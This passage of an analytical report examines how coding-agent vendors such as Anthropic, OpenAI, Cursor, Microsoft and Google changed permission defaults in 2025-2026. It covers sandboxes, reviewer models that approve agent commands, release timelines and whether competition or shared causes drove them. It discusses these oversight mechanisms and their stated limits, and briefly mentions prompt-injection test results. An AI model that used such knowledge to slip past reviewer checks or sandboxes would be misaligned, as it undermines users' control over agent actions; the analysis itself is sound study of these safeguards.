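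| November 2025 | Antigravity | | New product; the recommended preset lets the agent decide when to ask | |
| January 14, 2026 | Gemini CLI 0.24.0 | | | Folders untrusted by default |
| February 2026 | Cursor 2.5 | | Sandboxed commands can reach approved sites | |
| March 9, 2026 | VS Code 1.111 | Permissions picker and Autopilot preview | | |
| March 24, 2026 | Claude Code | Auto mode | | |
| About April 23, 2026 | Codex | Auto-review | | |
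| By May 2026 | Antigravity | | | Setup recommends asking before commands |
| May 29, 2026 | Cursor 3.6 | Auto-review for existing users | Auto-review for new users, by June 11 at the latest | |
| Mid-June 2026 | Claude Code 2.1.183 | | | Auto mode blocks discarding local work unless the user asked for it |
| July 2026 | Antigravity CLI 1.1.0 | | | Approval before edits |
| August 14, 2026 | Claude Code | | Auto mode on Pro, Max and Team | |
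| August 20, 2026 | Codex 0.149.0 | | | Approval for every command in folders marked untrusted |
| September 25–28, 2026 | Claude Code | | Auto mode for interactive sessions on nearly all plans | |
| October 16, 2026 | Claude Code | | | Some scripted sessions return to manual mode |
| October 19–22, 2026 | VS Code 1.143 | | No separate prompt before fetched web text enters the chat | |
| October 28, 2026 | VS Code 1.144 | Assisted permissions, general release | | |

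In the earliest entry, GitHub (2024) announced that Copilot would apply multi-file edits directly in the editor, where users could review them. Cursor described a similar arrangement 49 days later and may already have had it. Before most of these agents existed, therefore, vendors were releasing similar features within weeks of each other.

### Gaps between releases

| Change | Earlier release | Later release | Days between |
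|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Codex default, about August 7, 2025 | Claude Code option, October 2025 | 55–85 |
| Sandbox | Codex default, about August 7, 2025 | Cursor default on Macs, late October 2025 | About 80–85 |
| Reviewer model as an option | Claude Code, March 24, 2026 | Codex, about April 23 | About 30 |
| Reviewer model as an option | Codex, about April 23 | Cursor, May 29 | About 36 |
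| Reviewer model as an option | Cursor, May 29 | Copilot general release, October 28 | 152 |
| Reviewer model as the starting mode | Cursor, between May 29 and June 11 | Claude Code, August 14 | 64–77 |

Copilot's preview began on an unknown date between early April and October 14, so Microsoft may have let some users try a reviewer model before Cursor did.

Cursor's change of starting mode is also hard to date. The gap to Claude Code would be 52 days if counted from June 23, when Cursor's documentation began to call Auto-review the default. But Gomes and McPeak had already called it the default in their article, which Plushcap's *June 2026 Summaries* (2026) dates to June 11. They wrote that Cursor had launched Auto-review "this week", but version 3.6, which added it to the editor, came out on May 29. Cursor may have released the feature gradually or published the article late. Tech Dev Notes'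 *CLI Changelog* (2026) shows that Auto-review reached Cursor's command-line agent on June 22, 24 days after the editor.

### The March 2026 cluster

Several releases in March 2026 looked like a rush towards agents that approve their own actions. Machine Herald's *VS Code Shifts to Weekly Releases and Introduces Autopilot Mode* (2026), an article credited to a Claude model, reported that Google had released its auto-approve mode in the same week as Microsoft's Autopilot preview. It presented this as a sign that the industry was moving towards delegation.

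Most of the cluster consisted of older features. Google's mode dated from mid-2025, according to a later passage in the same article, and VS Code had offered automatic approval of every tool call for even longer. Autopilot was new, but users of the stable version of VS Code had to turn on a setting to get it.

The remaining pair of releases is Autopilot on March 9 and Claude Code's auto mode on March 24. Anthropic's employees had been using auto mode since January, so it wasn't developed in response to Autopilot. The two also work differently, since Autopilot removes approvals without adding a reviewer.

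### Signs that vendors watched each other

In its August announcement, Anthropic compared auto mode with Codex, using Trajectory Labs' prompt injection results. The test used the versions available on July 17, four weeks before Anthropic changed its default, so Anthropic was paying attention to OpenAI's product.

But the announcement compared auto mode with Codex rather than with Cursor's Auto-review, even though Cursor was the only rival that had already changed its starting mode. If Anthropic had mainly been trying to catch up on defaults, Cursor would have been the more obvious comparison. The choice of Codex fits a broader effort to show that Claude was safer than OpenAI's models.

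Cursor's reviewer has the same name as OpenAI's and came out about five weeks later. Trębacz and colleagues noted that OpenAI had published the code for its version, so Cursor's engineers could have studied it. Both products also put the sandbox first and the reviewer second. Claude Code and Codex both have a limit of three blocks in a row.

Engineers working on the same problem could arrive at these designs independently, but they are less likely to arrive at identical wording. Microsoft calls terminal auto-approval a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", and Cursor used the same phrase about Auto-review. Microsoft's page is undated, so it isn't clear which company used the phrase first. Even if one company copied the other's warning, that would be weak evidence of why it changed its default.

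Gomes and McPeak didn't cite Anthropic or OpenAI as a reason for Auto-review. They wrote that being a "multi-model company" had helped Cursor choose a fast reviewer, because it could try models from many providers. This was probably a selling point against rivals that mainly use their own models.

The clearest evidence of competition for users is an import tool. OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026) lists a June feature, "Migrate to Codex," that imports a user's setup from Claude Code and Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent. Codex offers it during onboarding. The entry doesn't make clear whether the import includes permission rules.

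OpenAI kept manual approval as the default for these new users. Since August, someone who switched from Claude Code to Codex and kept the defaults in both would have gone from usually seeing no prompts in the example task to seeing four. If OpenAI had thought that approval prompts were driving away many users, this default would have been an obvious one to change.

Microsoft has made it especially easy to switch agents. VS Code users can run Claude or Codex on a Copilot subscription, and from version 1.141 they can continue a Codex chat with a Copilot model. Microsoft suggests this "after reaching your ChatGPT usage limit", according to Releasebot's copy of the release notes. VS Code can also give several agents the same task and show the results side by side, which may make an agent that waits for approval look slow.

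Microsoft may still have less reason than its rivals to match every default, because it keeps its subscribers whichever agent they choose. It also doesn't adopt all of the other companies' rules. Its documentation lists three permission modes for Claude sessions in VS Code, and auto mode isn't one of them.

### What product staff said

Staff comments suggest that users' impatience with prompts drove the changes more than rivals' releases did. In June 2025, a user complained to Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, about clicking "Continue" in Copilot "like it's my full-time job". Visual Studio Magazine (2025) reported that Dohmke recommended the experimental setting that approves every tool call. Microsoft didn't change the default in response, and three months later it made the experimental setting harder to turn on.

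Claude Code users wanted a middle option too. The blogger thezvi called auto mode "famously requested" in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*.

*A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), an interview with Anthropic's Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, is the fullest account from a product team. Wu remembered reading every approval prompt "extremely carefully" when Claude Code came out in February 2025, and often refusing. Wu said the team could delegate more work with each new model. Shihipar had used auto mode for so long that it was hard to remember pressing "yes" to prompts.

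Wu also said that Anthropic gives features to its employees first and releases them only if enough people keep using them. By July, almost everyone at the company used auto mode. When Willison asked about safety, Wu and Shihipar talked about this internal use and outside testers, and didn't mention a competitor.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to invest in auto mode even if no other coding agent had changed. Claude Tag, its agent that works in a team's Slack channels, uses auto mode, and Shihipar said this was what made the product work.

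These comments are limited evidence, because people promoting a product at a conference are unlikely to say they copied a rival. Wu also said that many new users still liked the screen that asks them to approve an edit. Five or six weeks later, new users on three plans no longer saw that screen by default.

### Causes the vendors shared

All the vendors were building on models that could work longer without help, and they often released approval features around the same time as their own new models. OpenAI listed its automatic approval reviews in the same changelog entry as GPT-5.5. VibeCodeHQ dates Cursor's Composer 2.5, a model with better multi-step reasoning, to May 18, 11 days before Auto-review. In August, Anthropic wrote that auto mode made it more practical to leave Claude Opus 5 running for hours.

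These gaps are shorter than most of the gaps between rivals' releases, but vendors release models so often that some releases would fall near an approval change by chance. Longer-running models are a plausible shared cause of the changes, though not one separate from competition, because vendors also compete over models.

Developers were also spending less time at the keyboard while their agents worked. OpenAI let people direct Codex from their phones in May 2026, and Cursor released a test version of its iPhone app on June 29. Wu said many people left Claude Code running on a locked laptop at night and directed it by phone from the couch. A research team at the retailer Wayfair ran up to 20 Cursor agents in parallel. Frequent approval prompts are a much bigger problem for these users than for someone watching a single agent.

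Technical dependencies may explain why sandboxes came before reviewer models. A sandbox lets routine commands run freely, but some requests still need wider access. Shihipar said fixed rules couldn't handle all the edge cases, so auto mode could judge whether a request to leave the sandbox made sense. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor all released a sandbox first and a reviewer later, which is the order to expect under this explanation even if none of them had copied another.

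Operating systems also affected release dates. Cursor's default sandbox started on Macs because other systems weren't ready. Microsoft announced sandboxing for Copilot on Windows, macOS and Linux on October 7, 2026, three weeks before the general release of assisted permissions. But the two features work separately, so Microsoft may not have been waiting for the sandbox before releasing assisted permissions.

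Work on reviewer models began well before the releases. Anthropic began using one internally between 52 and 82 days before its public preview and more than six months before the default changed. Neither OpenAI's nor Cursor's Auto-review could have given Anthropic the idea, though either could have affected its later schedule.

OpenAI and Microsoft were also exploring the use of models to review commands before Anthropic released auto mode on March 24, 2026. OpenAI had tried showing users a model's assessment of risk in October 2025. By April 30, 2026, most of the tokens used in the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI came from Auto-review mode, which would be hard to achieve if work had started only after Anthropic's release. In July 2025, 258 days before auto mode, Microsoft had written about letting a model judge commands, but it was the last of the four companies to make such a feature generally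 available. The order of the releases may therefore not match the order in which the companies had the idea.

Staged rollouts explain part of the gap between Cursor's change and Anthropic's. According to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026), auto mode reached the Pro plan that week, so it could hardly have become the default there earlier. By the time Cursor released Auto-review, Anthropic had already made auto mode available on all three plans that would get the new default in August.

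Anthropic also stopped charging for the classifier's extra tokens when it announced the new default. Otherwise, the default would have raised usage costs for people who hadn't chosen it. Competition may have made Anthropic more willing to absorb the cost, but dropping the charge would have made sense even without rivals.

Finally, the spread of broad allow rules among Claude Code users gave Anthropic a reason to act soon, whatever Cursor did.

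### Changes that a race doesn't predict

OpenAI's and Microsoft's choices suggest that vendors were not simply racing to remove prompts. OpenAI had a working reviewer about five weeks before Cursor and reported good results from its own staff, so in such a race it should have been among the first to change its starting mode again. Yet there was no sign of a new default on November 18, 173 days after Cursor 3.6 and 96 days after Anthropic's change. Microsoft also kept manual permissions as the default after the general release of assisted permissions.

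Some changes went in the opposite direction soon after a rival loosened its rules. Microsoft added approval for sensitive files 35 days after Codex adopted its looser default. Twelve days after auto mode became the default in Claude Code, Microsoft withdrew the default sandbox it had been testing on half of VS Code users. Google made Antigravity's recommended preset stricter while Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor were releasing reviewer models. Anthropic returned some scripted sessions to manual mode in October.

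Competition could still have influenced these decisions, because vendors also compete for security-conscious customers. Anthropic's comparison with Codex was aimed at such customers, and administrators may prefer a product with stricter defaults. But if competition can explain both fewer and more prompts, it doesn't predict what a vendor will do next. The competitive argument would also have to explain why Cursor and Anthropic changed their starting modes while OpenAI and Microsoft didn't.

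### Why the dates can't settle it

The short gaps are less surprising than they look. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor released their reviewers within 66 days of each other, and Microsoft's general release followed later in the year. If the four companies had each picked a release day independently and at random within the same year, at least three of the four releases would fall within some 66-day period about 27% of the time.

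The calculation is only a rough guide, since companies don't pick release days at random, but it shows that clustering alone is weak evidence of a connection. If the releases were connected, either imitation or a shared cause could explain the cluster. Better models and complaints about approval prompts, for example, would have reached all the vendors at about the same time.

Frequent updates make it even easier to find a short gap. Microsoft has released VS Code weekly since March 2026, so a new version usually follows any rival's change within a week. A convincing test would need either internal records of when each company made its decision or a rival's release that came when the other causes were absent, and neither is available for these products.

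Evidence of a commercial motive wouldn't disprove the safety argument either, because a reviewer that keeps people away from full bypass can also make the product more attractive. Anthropic gave both kinds of reason in August, and Trębacz and colleagues listed both lost productivity and security risks as problems with frequent prompts.

Vendors could have a commercial reason to change the defaults even without rivals, because agents that run longer use more of the computing time that vendors sell. Microsoft notes that Autopilot consumes a user's paid AI credits. The commercial and safety reasons conflict mainly for people who read every prompt, since auto mode may let them finish more work but protect them less well than their own review does.
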